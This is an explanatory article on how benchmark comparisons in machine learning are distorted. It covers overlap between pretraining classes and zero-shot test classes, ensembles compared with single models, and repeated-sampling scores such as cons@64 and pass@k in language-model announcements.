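Xian and colleagues drew new splits with the same number of test classes, none of which were among the 1,000 pretraining classes. They also scored every method by per-class accuracy (balanced accuracy for more than two classes), which counts each class equally however many images it has. AWA2, for example, has 1,645 photographs of horses and 100 of moles. The last column below is the average change over the 13 methods, calculated from their results.

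| Dataset | Test classes | Old test classes used in pretraining | Average change on the new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | 10 | 6 | −16.5 |
| AWA2 | 10 | 6 | −16.4 |
| aPY | 12 | 7 | +0.6 |
| SUN | 72 | 6 | −1.9 |
| CUB | 50 | 1 | −0.8 |

Every method lost accuracy on AWA1, but the losses ranged from 8.7 to 27.6 points:

| Method | AWA1, old | AWA1, new | CUB, old | CUB, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
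| SAE | 80.6 | 53.0 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| GFZSL | 80.5 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| SYNC | 72.2 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| SSE | 68.8 | 60.1 | 43.7 | 43.9 |

ALE and SJE learn a matrix like $W$ by scoring the right class above the wrong ones. SAE also learns one, but requires that the attributes can reconstruct the image features. SYNC builds a classifier for each new class from shared building blocks, SSE describes images and classes as mixtures of training classes, and GFZSL predicts the distribution of a class's feature vectors from its attributes.

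Overlap can distort a comparison even when every method uses the same extractor. On AWA1, SAE led SSE by 11.8 points on the old split but trailed it by 7.1 on the new one, falling from first place to ninth. Across the datasets, SYNC fell from second place to seventh, while GFZSL and ALE held up best. An earlier version of the study, by Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, covered ten methods, not including SAE or GFZSL. In that version, SYNC led on the old split and ALE on the new one.

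### Why the drop follows the overlap

An extractor that has learned to separate chimpanzees from 999 other classes will place new chimpanzee photographs close together in feature space. The zero-shot method then only has to match this cluster to the right description. Xian and colleagues found that all methods did better on test classes that overlapped with the extractor's training classes than on the other test classes.

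Per-class accuracy makes the effect easy to estimate. Let $\rho$ be the share of test classes used in pretraining, $a_o$ the average accuracy on those classes, and $a_n$ the accuracy on the rest. The old score is $\rho a_o+(1-\rho)a_n$. If the classes in the new split are about as hard as the rest, the new score is $a_n$, and

$$\text{drop}=\rho\,(a_o-a_n).$$

On AWA1, $\rho=0.6$ and the average drop is 16.5, so pretraining on a class would raise accuracy on that class by about 27 points. If the same were true on the other datasets, the drop would be 2.3 on SUN, where $\rho=6/72$, and 0.5 on CUB, where $\rho=1/50$. The actual drops were 1.9 and 0.8. The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude model, though such small drops could also have other causes.

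The model fails on aPY. With 7 of 12 classes overlapping, it predicts a drop of 16 points, but nine methods improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. A new split changes which classes are in the test set as well as whether the extractor has seen them, and because aPY has only 32 classes, which are varied, the effect of the first change can hide the effect of the second. The new aPY test set has three times as many images as the old one, and the new training set has less than half as many as before. Xian and colleagues had already warned that results on aPY aren't conclusive.

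The other datasets lost training images too, because the new splits reserve about a fifth of the images of the training classes for a separate test. The smaller training set can't explain much of the drop on AWA1, since CUB and SUN lost the same share and their scores barely changed. AWA1's new test classes may be harder. AWA2 shows nearly the same drop with different photographs, but it uses the same animals, so that result can't rule out this explanation.

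### Other mismatches in the published scores

Before changing the splits, Xian and colleagues tried to reproduce published results and traced several differences to their causes. SYNC's reported 62.8% on SUN came from features trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs that shares classes with both the training and test parts of SUN. With ImageNet features, SYNC scored 59.1% on the standard split. Overlap doesn't account for all of the 3.7-point difference, because a network trained on scenes should describe scenes better even without shared classes.

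The SAE paper reported 84.7% on AWA1, about 4 points above the 80.6% in the common test. The paper measured accuracy per image, and switching to per-class accuracy lowered the score to 82.0%. It also used an improved GoogLeNet and averaged its features over five random crops of each image, which probably accounts for most of the remaining 1.4 points.

The papers on SSE and ESZSL tested on 10 SUN classes, while the standard split has 72. Random guessing gets 10% right with 10 classes and 1.4% with 72. ESZSL scored 64.3% in a rerun on the 10 classes and 57.3% on the standard split with ResNet features. The study's text gives SSE's 10-class score as 74.5%, but its table gives 82.5% as published and 83.0% as rerun. The table is more likely to be right, because it matches the 0.5-point improvement reported in the text. On the standard split, SSE scored 54.5%. The rerun did not reproduce SSE's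 published score of 76.3% on AWA1. It gave 64.9%, and even tuning on the test set only raised that to 73.8%.

A clean split doesn't settle which method is best, either. Xian and colleagues also tested generalised zero-shot learning, in which the system can answer with a training class as well as a test class. GFZSL's accuracy on AWA1's unseen classes fell from 68.3% to 1.8%, because it assigned nearly all their images to training classes. ALE scored 16.8%. On ImageNet, where they trained on the 1,000 pretraining classes and tested on others, SYNC came first with 9.3% on the 1,509 most closely related classes, and GFZSL scored 1.5%. They were cautious about SYNC's result because its authors had supplied the word vectors used in place of attributes.

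Some methods also learn from unlabelled test images. Doing so raised GFZSL's accuracy from 63.8% to 78.6% on AWA2's new split. Xian and colleagues consider it unfair to compare such methods with ones that never see those images.

Later papers could report both splits. Mishra, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, proposed generating artificial feature vectors for the unseen classes and training an ordinary classifier on them. They got 85.8% on the old AWA1 split and 71.4% on the new one, and called their results on the older splits "inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning". Their 5.8-point lead over SJE on the new split still compares their VGG features with SJE's ResNet features, and they found VGG about 2 points better on this dataset.

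### The same problem in video

Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, found an even larger overlap in video. Zero-shot systems for recognising actions mostly used extractors trained on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 kinds of action. Kinetics covered 70 of the 101 classes in UCF101, 29 of 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of 16 in Olympics, the three usual benchmarks. Papers normally chose half the classes at random for testing, so the extractor had probably been trained on most of their "unseen" actions.

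Comparing class names isn't enough to find such overlaps. For example, the videos in UCF101's "typing" class mostly show the action labelled "using computer" in Kinetics. Gowda and colleagues therefore ran I3D, a network trained on Kinetics, on the benchmark videos to see which Kinetics labels it predicted, and used a language model to compare the meanings of the class names. They also treated broader and narrower versions of an action as overlapping, such as "playing cricket" and "cricket bowling". They kept "pizza tossing" in the test set because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics videos of making pizza.

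Their split, TruZe, puts all overlapping classes in the training part. This leaves 31 test classes in UCF101 and 22 in HMDB51, and too few in Olympics to be useful. They compared it with the average of ten random splits of the same sizes:

| Method | UCF101, random | UCF101, TruZe | HMDB51, random | HMDB51, TruZe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latem | 21.4 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| SYNC | 22.1 | 15.3 | 18.1 | 11.6 |
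| OD | 28.4 | 22.9 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| E2E | 46.6 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| CLASTER | 47.1 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 33.2 |

As with AWA1, the TruZe test classes might just be harder. Gowda and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison for several methods with hand-crafted features that track moving points through a video. These features need no pretraining, so overlap can't affect them. The difference between the random splits and TruZe was large with I3D features but nearly disappeared with the hand-crafted ones. This is the best evidence in either study that overlap causes the drop.

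A second way to avoid the problem, used in E2E, is to remove the Kinetics classes that resemble the test classes and train a new extractor on the rest. As expected, E2E loses only 1.1 and 1.7 points on TruZe, but CLASTER loses only slightly more without that precaution. Retraining an extractor for each benchmark also takes far more work than changing the split.

Overlap also inflates few-shot scores. Given one labelled example of each of five HMDB51 actions, the TRX method scored 50.5% on the usual split and 33.5% on a version of TruZe. On the usual split, the extractor had already learned from hundreds of labelled videos of actions in the test.

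### Pretraining on the web

These checks were possible because ImageNet and Kinetics have lists of classes. CLIP and similar models learn from captioned web images, which come with no such list. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picking the closest phrase. Researchers call this zero-shot because the model wasn't trained on the benchmark's labelled images, though it may have seen thousands of captioned photos of zebras.

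Papers now routinely use "zero-shot" in the newer sense. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and then tests it on 15 "zero-shot" datasets. One is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, dogs and trucks, all of which ImageNet also covers. *Generate, Transduct, Adapt* (2025) describes another common protocol, in which researchers adapt CLIP on half of a dataset's classes and test it on the "unseen" other half. Those classes are unseen only during the adaptation. Both set-ups reasonably test whether a model can be used without new labels, but not whether it can recognise something it has never encountered.

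With web data, overlap is also a matter of degree. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) measures how often different concepts are mentioned in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. On average, a colour term appears in 2.16% of captions and a term for a stereotype in 0.0003%. Models trained on that data did better on groups of concepts that are mentioned often, such as animals and objects, than on rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions. Some of that difference may be because emotions are harder to see.

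A model can also have seen the style of a test image without having seen its class or the image itself. This matters for domain generalisation, where a system trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, is tested on another, such as sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination (copies or near-copies of test images) from domain contamination (other images in the same style). Earlier work had removed the near-copies from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well on drawings, which suggested real generalisation. But a classifier found that at least 6.4% of the cleaned data still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

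Mayilvahanan and colleagues then used classifiers to select 57 million natural photographs from LAION and trained CLIP only on those. The resulting model did markedly worse on drawings. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise therefore came from having seen drawings. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly finds, in smaller controlled experiments, that CLIP generalises weakly to new domains and still does worse than models trained on examples from the test domain.

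Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether newer methods for domain generalisation are better or just start from better extractors. For each test image, they measured how closely the untouched extractor's image vector matched the vector for the correct label:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\langle f_I(\text{image}),\,f_T(\text{label})\rangle}{\lVert f_I(\text{image})\rVert\,\lVert f_T(\text{label})\rVert}.$$

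After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on images with high alignment and could be almost zero on those with low alignment. Five datasets were split by alignment into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" parts. Recent methods excelled on the in-pretraining parts, sometimes beating a model trained on the target domain itself. All methods did poorly on the out-of-pretraining parts, where CLIPood, a recent method, scored slightly below a combination of older ones.

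The split by Teterwak and colleagues doesn't identify what the extractor has seen, although the names of its two parts suggest that it does. Low alignment means that the extractor represents an image poorly, and an unclear picture or a wrong label could cause this as easily as missing training data. When they searched LAION-400M for the most similar training image, that similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. The split is still good evidence that fine-tuning adds little where the extractor is weak.

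### When nobody outside knows the training data

Researchers can still build a clean split for a web-trained model if they can search its training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, collected images of 674 classes whose names never occur in LAION-400M, and of 324 comparable classes whose names do. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, clustered images of the absent classes only about 5 points less accurately than those of the present ones, but it was much worse at matching images of the absent classes to their names. Models trained on LAION-5B, the largest of the datasets, instead did better on the absent classes. Images of a class may also be in the training data even if its name isn't, since a photograph of a rare beetle may be captioned "my garden".

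The original CLIP's training data can't be searched for the test classes. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) notes that CLIP was trained on a proprietary dataset and OpenCLIP on public ones. Outsiders can't verify the condition $Y_{\text{pretrain}}\cap Y_{\text{test}}=\varnothing$ for a closed model, and for everyday classes it is almost certainly false. Searching LAION can show that a class is common on the web and therefore probably in the closed data. Failing to find a class there is much weaker evidence that the closed data lack it.

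Another option is to use a test that the web is unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C, an older robustness test, adds blur, noise and compression errors to photographs, but these flaws are common in web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models did much worse on LAION-C on average, but the best ones matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so familiar test material doesn't explain all the strong results of web-trained models. However, the method suits distortions better than classes, and the distance was measured only from LAION. For models trained on closed data, it is an informed guess that the test is unlike what they were trained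 on.

Open data allow better checks for test classes in pretraining data. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) introduces 128 million image-text pairs with labels for the concepts in each image. These labels would identify a beetle in an image even if the caption doesn't mention it. LAION's *News & releases* also announces open collections of audio and video.

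A matched comparison can still show that a new method built on a closed extractor scores higher than other methods using that extractor. It can't show that the method is better at recognising unseen classes, because SAE's lead on AWA1 also came from a matched comparison and disappeared on the clean split. Researchers who want to show that can repeat the comparison with an open extractor, after checking that its training data doesn't include the test classes.

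## Ensembles and repeated sampling set against single models

Two systems can share a feature extractor and a clean split but use different numbers of networks for each test item. Combining predictions raises scores on most kinds of benchmark, whatever the method, as the 15-model ensemble did for Google's captioning system. A paper that compares its own ensemble with another group's single model will therefore often show a gain unrelated to its proposed method.

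### Why averaging and voting help

Suppose $M$ models predict the numbers $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for an item whose true value is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each error splits into two parts, $f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Squaring both sides and averaging over the models gives

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2,$$

because the deviations from the average sum to zero and the cross term disappears. The error of the average equals the average error minus the spread of the predictions. If two models predict 4 and 8 and the truth is 7, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The spread is 4, so the averaged prediction of 6 has an error of 1. Averaging beats the typical member whenever the members disagree, but here it only ties with the better one, and if the truth were 8 it would do worse.

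The gain depends on how different the models are. If each model's prediction has variance $s^2$ from one training run to the next, and any two models have correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

If the models' errors are uncorrelated ($r=0$), averaging five models cuts the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If each pair of models has an error correlation of $r=0.5$, averaging five leaves 60% of the variance, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. The first few models provide most of the benefit, and averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share.

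Voting works in a similar way. If three independent classifiers are each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784.$$

A majority vote of five independent classifiers, each right 70% of the time, is right 83.7% of the time. If the classifiers are identical, accuracy stays at 70% however many vote. Voting can also lower accuracy, as when three independent classifiers that are each right 40% of the time fall to 35.2% together.

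The errors of real networks are much closer to identical than to independent. In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues trained five networks with each of ten methods for telling apart the 200 bird species in CUB. If five networks were each 87% accurate and made errors independently, a majority vote would be 98.2% accurate, and all five would be wrong on about one image in 27,000. In the experiment, all five networks trained with the same method were wrong on 6 to 9% of the images. For the five most recent methods, voting raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

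### What counts as a single model

Researchers can combine predictions, features or weights, and they don't always use the word "ensemble" for the result.

| Form | What runs for each test item | Fair label |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | Every network, followed by an average or vote | Ensemble |
| Networks from cross-validation folds | Every network, followed by an average | Ensemble |
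| Joined feature vectors | Several extractors and one classifier | Ensemble |
| Averaged image crops | One network, on several cut-outs of the image | Single model, with the number of crops |
| Averaged weights | One network, once | Single model |

In cross-validation, researchers divide the training data into parts, or folds, and train one network for each fold, holding that fold out for validation. Keeping all the networks and averaging their predictions produces an ensemble. Joined feature vectors, which also appear in metric learning, look more like a single model because one classifier makes the decision, but several trained extractors have to run first, and each contributes different information.

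Weight averaging is the clearest case of a combination that still counts as a single model. The final GoogLeNet, for example, averages the weights from different points in one training run, so it is one network and takes no more compute to run than any other of its size.

Some methods don't fit neatly into either category. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees but is called one model. WS-DAN, one of the bird classifiers that Anderson and colleagues tested, combines its prediction for the whole photograph with its predictions for enlarged parts of it. Stating how many trained networks run, and how many times, is more informative than calling a method an ensemble or a single model.

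Choosing the best of several training runs also gives a single model, but its score is biased in its favour if the run is chosen using the test set. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet, reports five runs of a 110-layer network on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, with a mean error of 6.61% and a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The best run had an error of 6.43%, which is 0.18 points below the mean. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.19 points. The paper's table gives the mean, the standard deviation and the best result, so readers can use the mean.

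### ImageNet records

Google won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest with seven versions of GoogLeNet. For each image, the team averaged the predictions of all seven networks over 144 crops, taken at different sizes and positions and from mirror images. The contest's measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label isn't among a system's five best guesses. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) shows what each part of this procedure contributed:

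| Networks | Crops | Relative cost | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.07% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.15% |
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 7.89% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8.09% |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 7.62% |
| 7 | 144 | 1,008 | 6.67% |

The error falls by about a third, even though the architecture is essentially the same in every row. Adding crops alone lowers the error by 2.18 points, and adding networks alone lowers it by 1.98. Adding both lowers it by 3.40 points, which is less than the sum of 4.16, as one would expect if both average out some of the same random variation.

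The runner-up, Oxford's VGG team, had an error of 7.32% with an ensemble. GoogLeNet had an error of 7.89% with one network and 144 crops, which would have placed it behind VGG. After the contest, VGG reduced its error to 7.1% for a single model and 6.8% for an ensemble. Its single model was then 0.8 percentage points better than GoogLeNet's, and its ensemble was 0.1 points worse.

The ranking changed even more clearly in that year's detection contest, where systems had to draw boxes around objects and were scored by mean average precision (higher is better). GoogLeNet won with 43.9% from six networks, ahead of the Deep Insight team with 40.5% from three. Among single models, Deep Insight led by 40.2% to 38.0%. Ensembling therefore added 0.3 points for Deep Insight and 5.9 for GoogLeNet, although Google's team also gives 40% as the starting point for its gain. Either way, a reader can't correct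 for ensembling by subtracting a standard amount, and the same is true for a better feature extractor.

Early claims that computers had overtaken people on ImageNet also depended on ensembles. *Deep Image* (2015) puts human top-5 error at an estimated 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) claims "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its subtitle, based on an ensemble with an error of 4.94%. *Batch Normalization* (2015) makes the same claim for an ensemble of six networks with an error of 4.82%. The best single models from these two papers had errors of 5.71% and 5.81%, both above the human estimate. A 152-layer ResNet was the first of these systems to get below that estimate as a single model, with an error of 4.49%.

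ResNet's results also show how far the choice of rows can change a gain. The table compares it with the batch-normalised network, which held the best earlier ensemble result in the ResNet team's comparison. Each cell gives the reduction in error:

| | Earlier single model (5.81%) | Earlier ensemble (4.82%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet single model (4.49%) | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet ensemble (3.57%) | 2.24 | 1.25 |

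The two matched comparisons give similar differences, 1.32 and 1.25 points, while the mismatched ones range from 0.33 to 2.24. The single-model scores come from validation images and the ensemble scores from test images, so the differences within a row or column are only approximate. ResNet's team made the cautious comparison itself, pointing out that its single model beat every earlier ensemble.

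Single-model results also depend on the test procedure. The same 152-layer ResNet had an error of 5.71% with ten crops and 4.49% with a more thorough procedure that averages over several image sizes. Two later papers from Google report these conditions clearly. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) lists the number of networks and crops beside each ensemble score, and *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) has separate tables for single crops, about ten crops, 144 crops and ensembles.

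### Birds and brain scans

Gains of a point or so matter most where methods are close together. Anderson and colleagues' five recent methods differ by 2.1 points on CUB when each uses one network. The ensembles below average the class probabilities of five networks trained with the same method:

| Method | One network (average) | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| DCL | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| MaxEnt | 87.1% | 88.4% |
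| MPN-COV | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| S3N | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| WS-DAN | 89.2% | 90.0% |

DCL is the weakest method in both columns. But an ensemble of five DCL networks beats a single network of every other method except WS-DAN, so a paper proposing DCL could have claimed second place by reporting only its ensemble result.

Combining different methods seemed to help far more. One WS-DAN network and one MPN-COV network together reached 94.4%, so the pair made about half as many mistakes as WS-DAN alone. Different methods do make more varied mistakes, but this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Anderson and colleagues were surprised to find that mixed ensembles often did better on the original CUB than on a version with corrected labels, although single networks did 2 to 3 points worse on the original. They suspected that the wrong labels made the networks complement each other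 better. A fault in the evaluation could also produce this pattern.

In medical imaging, an ensemble may have decided a contest. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Network Ensembles for White Matter Hyperintensities Segmentation in MR Images*, describe the system that won a 2017 competition among 20 teams. The task was to mark white matter hyperintensities, bright patches on brain scans that are common in older people. If $G$ is the area marked by an expert and $P$ the area marked by the system, the Dice score measures their overlap:

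$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|G\cap P|}{|G|+|P|}.$$

The winners averaged three networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and orders of training data. They scored 0.80 on the hidden scans, against 0.78 for the runner-up. In a separate test on 12 of the public scans, ensembling had added 0.02, as much as the winning margin.

The competition also used four other measures, and Li and colleagues report how ensembling affected each. If those effects carried over to the hidden scans, a single network would have tied with the runner-up on Dice, trailed it on three measures and led on one. That is a rough estimate from 12 scans, and two of the five effects weren't statistically significant. Still, it makes the win weak evidence that the network's design was better than the runner-up's.

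Li and colleagues also compared an ensemble of five networks with the one that did best on validation data. The ensemble's Dice score was 1.7 points higher on the 0–100 scale, but its estimate of total lesion volume was slightly worse. Performance improved up to about five networks and then levelled off. Results varied less between repeated trainings as the ensemble grew, as the variance formula predicts.

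### Trees, neural networks and TabArena

Researchers have long argued over whether neural networks can match boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, on tabular data (spreadsheets of numbers and categories). The answer depends partly on ensembling. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. It reports results for most models with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and as a weighted ensemble of versions with different settings.

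They rank the models by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. The probability that model A beats model B on a dataset is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times out of eleven. With tuning alone, CatBoost, a tree method, comes first. With ensembling, it drops to fourth behind TabM and RealMLP, which are neural networks, and LightGBM, another tree method. All three would rank below CatBoost without their ensembles. A paper that reported only tuned models and one that reported only ensembles could reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments.

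A "single model" may itself be an ensemble. Erickson and colleagues call the ensembled neural networks the strongest "single models", meaning that all the members of each ensemble are of one kind. Even the rows for default settings mostly use eight models from cross-validation. The exceptions are foundation models, which are pretrained on other tables and which the team refitted on all the available training data. When the team replaced cross-validation with a single validation set, every model did worse, and the ranking favoured those that already use ensembling internally.

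Later researchers can reuse TabArena's baselines fairly safely because TabArena reports the conditions behind its scores. *TabPrep* (2026), on preparing table columns before training, takes all its baseline results from TabArena and uses the same splits, validation procedure and computing limits. It also reports default, tuned and ensembled results separately, as TabArena does, so readers can compare each result with baselines of the same kind.

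### Many answers from one language model

A language model can act as its own ensemble. It usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Repeated sampling draws $k$ answers and combines them or chooses among them.

Majority vote, often labelled cons@$k$ for "consensus", returns the most frequent final answer. With many draws, the result depends on whether the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the vote will almost always be right when no wrong answer comes up more than 20% of the time, but almost always wrong when one comes up 50% of the time. Voting suits mathematics problems with short answers, but not essays or programs, which rarely match word for word.

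In best-of-$k$, a scorer rates $k$ answers and the system returns the highest-rated one. The scorer may be another trained model or the model's own confidence. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested 34 confidence measures on 20 datasets with models that read both text and images. They tried 24 combinations, including three answers from one model and one answer from each of several models. Choosing by confidence could do better or worse than a combination's best member, depending on the dataset, the members and the wording of the question.

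Smith and Ferrie set a strict benchmark by comparing each ensemble with its best member, since a user won't know in advance which member is best on a given dataset. But they also write that one can usually find a confidence measure that works for a given combination. Picking the best of 34 measures after seeing the scores makes ensembling look better than it would be for a user who had to choose beforehand. They recommend starting with several answers from one strong model.

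The third common figure, pass@$k$, is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. To estimate it for a problem, researchers draw $n\ge k$ answers and count the $c$ correct ones. A random group of $k$ answers contains no correct one with probability $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, the estimate for $k=5$ is $1-56/252$, or 78%, although a single answer is right only 20% of the time. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives estimates that are too low on average.

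Pass@$k$ measures how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. This is an upper limit for any vote or scorer that chooses from the same $k$ answers. It doesn't measure how often a user gets a correct answer, because somebody still has to find the correct one among the $k$. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Pass@$k$ comes close to usable performance only when the user has a reliable check, such as a program that verifies proofs. The hidden tests of a coding benchmark are not such a check, since users don't have them for their own problems.

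### The Grok 3 chart

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a new reasoning model with a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. The text gives the condition, cons@64, so the score comes from a majority vote over 64 answers per problem. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared this with a one-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

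| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | – |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

Grok 3 leads o3-mini by 6.7 points when Grok 3 votes over 64 answers and o3-mini gives one, but trails it by 9.3 when both give one answer. Voting therefore added 16 points to Grok 3's score. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. The two scores still aren't comparable, though his complaint about OpenAI may be fair. A comparison at 64 answers would need o3-mini's score with voting, which the chart didn't include.

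The mismatch doesn't always change the order. Towards AI lists both kinds of score on the previous year's AIME for Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 3 leads by 83.9% to 61.3% with one answer and by 93.3% to 80.0% with what the newsletter calls parallel scaling. The parallel-scaling scores aren't fully matched either, because xAI took a vote over 64 answers, while *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes a trained scorer picking the best of 256 answers.

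### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 489 tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, from February 2025, claimed the state of the art on this benchmark. Its best-known figure, 70.3%, differed from an ordinary score in two ways.

First, Anthropic made several attempts at each task in parallel and ranked them to choose one. Second, as Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* explains, the company scored only the 489 tasks that worked with its own systems. Awesome Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives the score without parallel attempts on the same 489 tasks as 63.7%, and Towards AI lists 62.3% without the subset. The two lower figures appear to describe the same result, since

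$$\frac{0.637\times489}{500}=0.623.$$

In other words, 62.3% is the score if the 11 missing tasks count as failures.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 500, with the missing 11 as failures | One | 62.3% |
| 489 | One | 63.7% |
| 489 | Several, with one chosen | 70.3% |

The subset therefore accounts for at most 1.4 points of the difference between 62.3% and 70.3%, and the parallel attempts account for 6.6. A reader can set limits on the effect of any subset. If a system scores $s$ on $n$ of $N$ tasks, its score on all of them must satisfy

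$$\frac{sn}{N}\le s_{\text{all}}\le\frac{sn+(N-n)}{N}.$$

For 70.3%, the limits are 68.8% and 71.0%. Such small omissions often matter little. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* used a recommended list that leaves out 1,762 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and including them raised top-5 error by only about 0.1 points. However, the limits widen quickly as more tasks are left out, and two companies that leave out different tasks aren't using quite the same benchmark.

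Claude 3.7 Sonnet still leads OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 49.3%, but the lead shrinks from 21 points to 13 when Claude also makes one attempt and the missing tasks count as failures. Anthropic published the scores with and without parallel attempts, but the higher score soon appeared without that condition. The caption under 70.3% on Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* reads only "Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on SWE-bench Verified".

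The newsletter article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* describes the 70.3% as an average over 16 trials and doesn't mention the parallel attempts. Averaging scores over 16 runs reduces noise without changing the expected score, whereas choosing among several answers to each task does change it. A reader would reasonably take 70.3% for what Claude achieves in one attempt.

xAI's next release separated the conditions more clearly. Scientific American reported three scores for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions: 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the question together. Tools thus added 13.2 points and the extra agents another 5.8. The version with several agents cost $300 a month, ten times as much as the regular one.

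### Which comparison to make

Comparing single models is usually the best test of a method, because it excludes the gain that any method could get from combining more networks. Comparing ensembles of equal size, combined in the same way, then shows whether the method's advantage remains when every method has that gain. The advantage may disappear if the method mainly makes results steadier between training runs, because averaging would have removed that variance anyway.

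Someone choosing a system to use may care more about how systems compare when they use similar amounts of computation. In GoogLeNet's table, seven networks with one crop each have an error of 8.09% and require seven network evaluations per image, while one network with ten crops has an error of 9.15% and requires ten. The ensemble is more accurate and takes less computation to run, but it takes about seven times as much training.

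*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compares ensembles with a single very large network on 19 image tasks, each with 1,000 training examples. Ensembles of ResNet-50 networks, averaging nine or ten members, scored 76.8%. The large network, which has 40 times as many weights as one ResNet-50, scored 76.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two are about equally accurate, but ensembles could match the large network with less than a sixth of the computing per image. On natural photographs alone, the large network led by 86.0% to 82.6%.

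The saving applies only to using the ensemble. To build one for a single task, Mustafa and colleagues usually chose 15 networks from a pool of hundreds of pretrained ones and fine-tuned each with four learning-rate schedules, which gave 60 candidates. A fair comparison at equal compute therefore requires stating whether the total covers training, use or both. For language models, counting answers isn't enough either, because the amount of computing used for the private reasoning behind one answer can vary widely. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* handles this by listing the cost per task beside each score.

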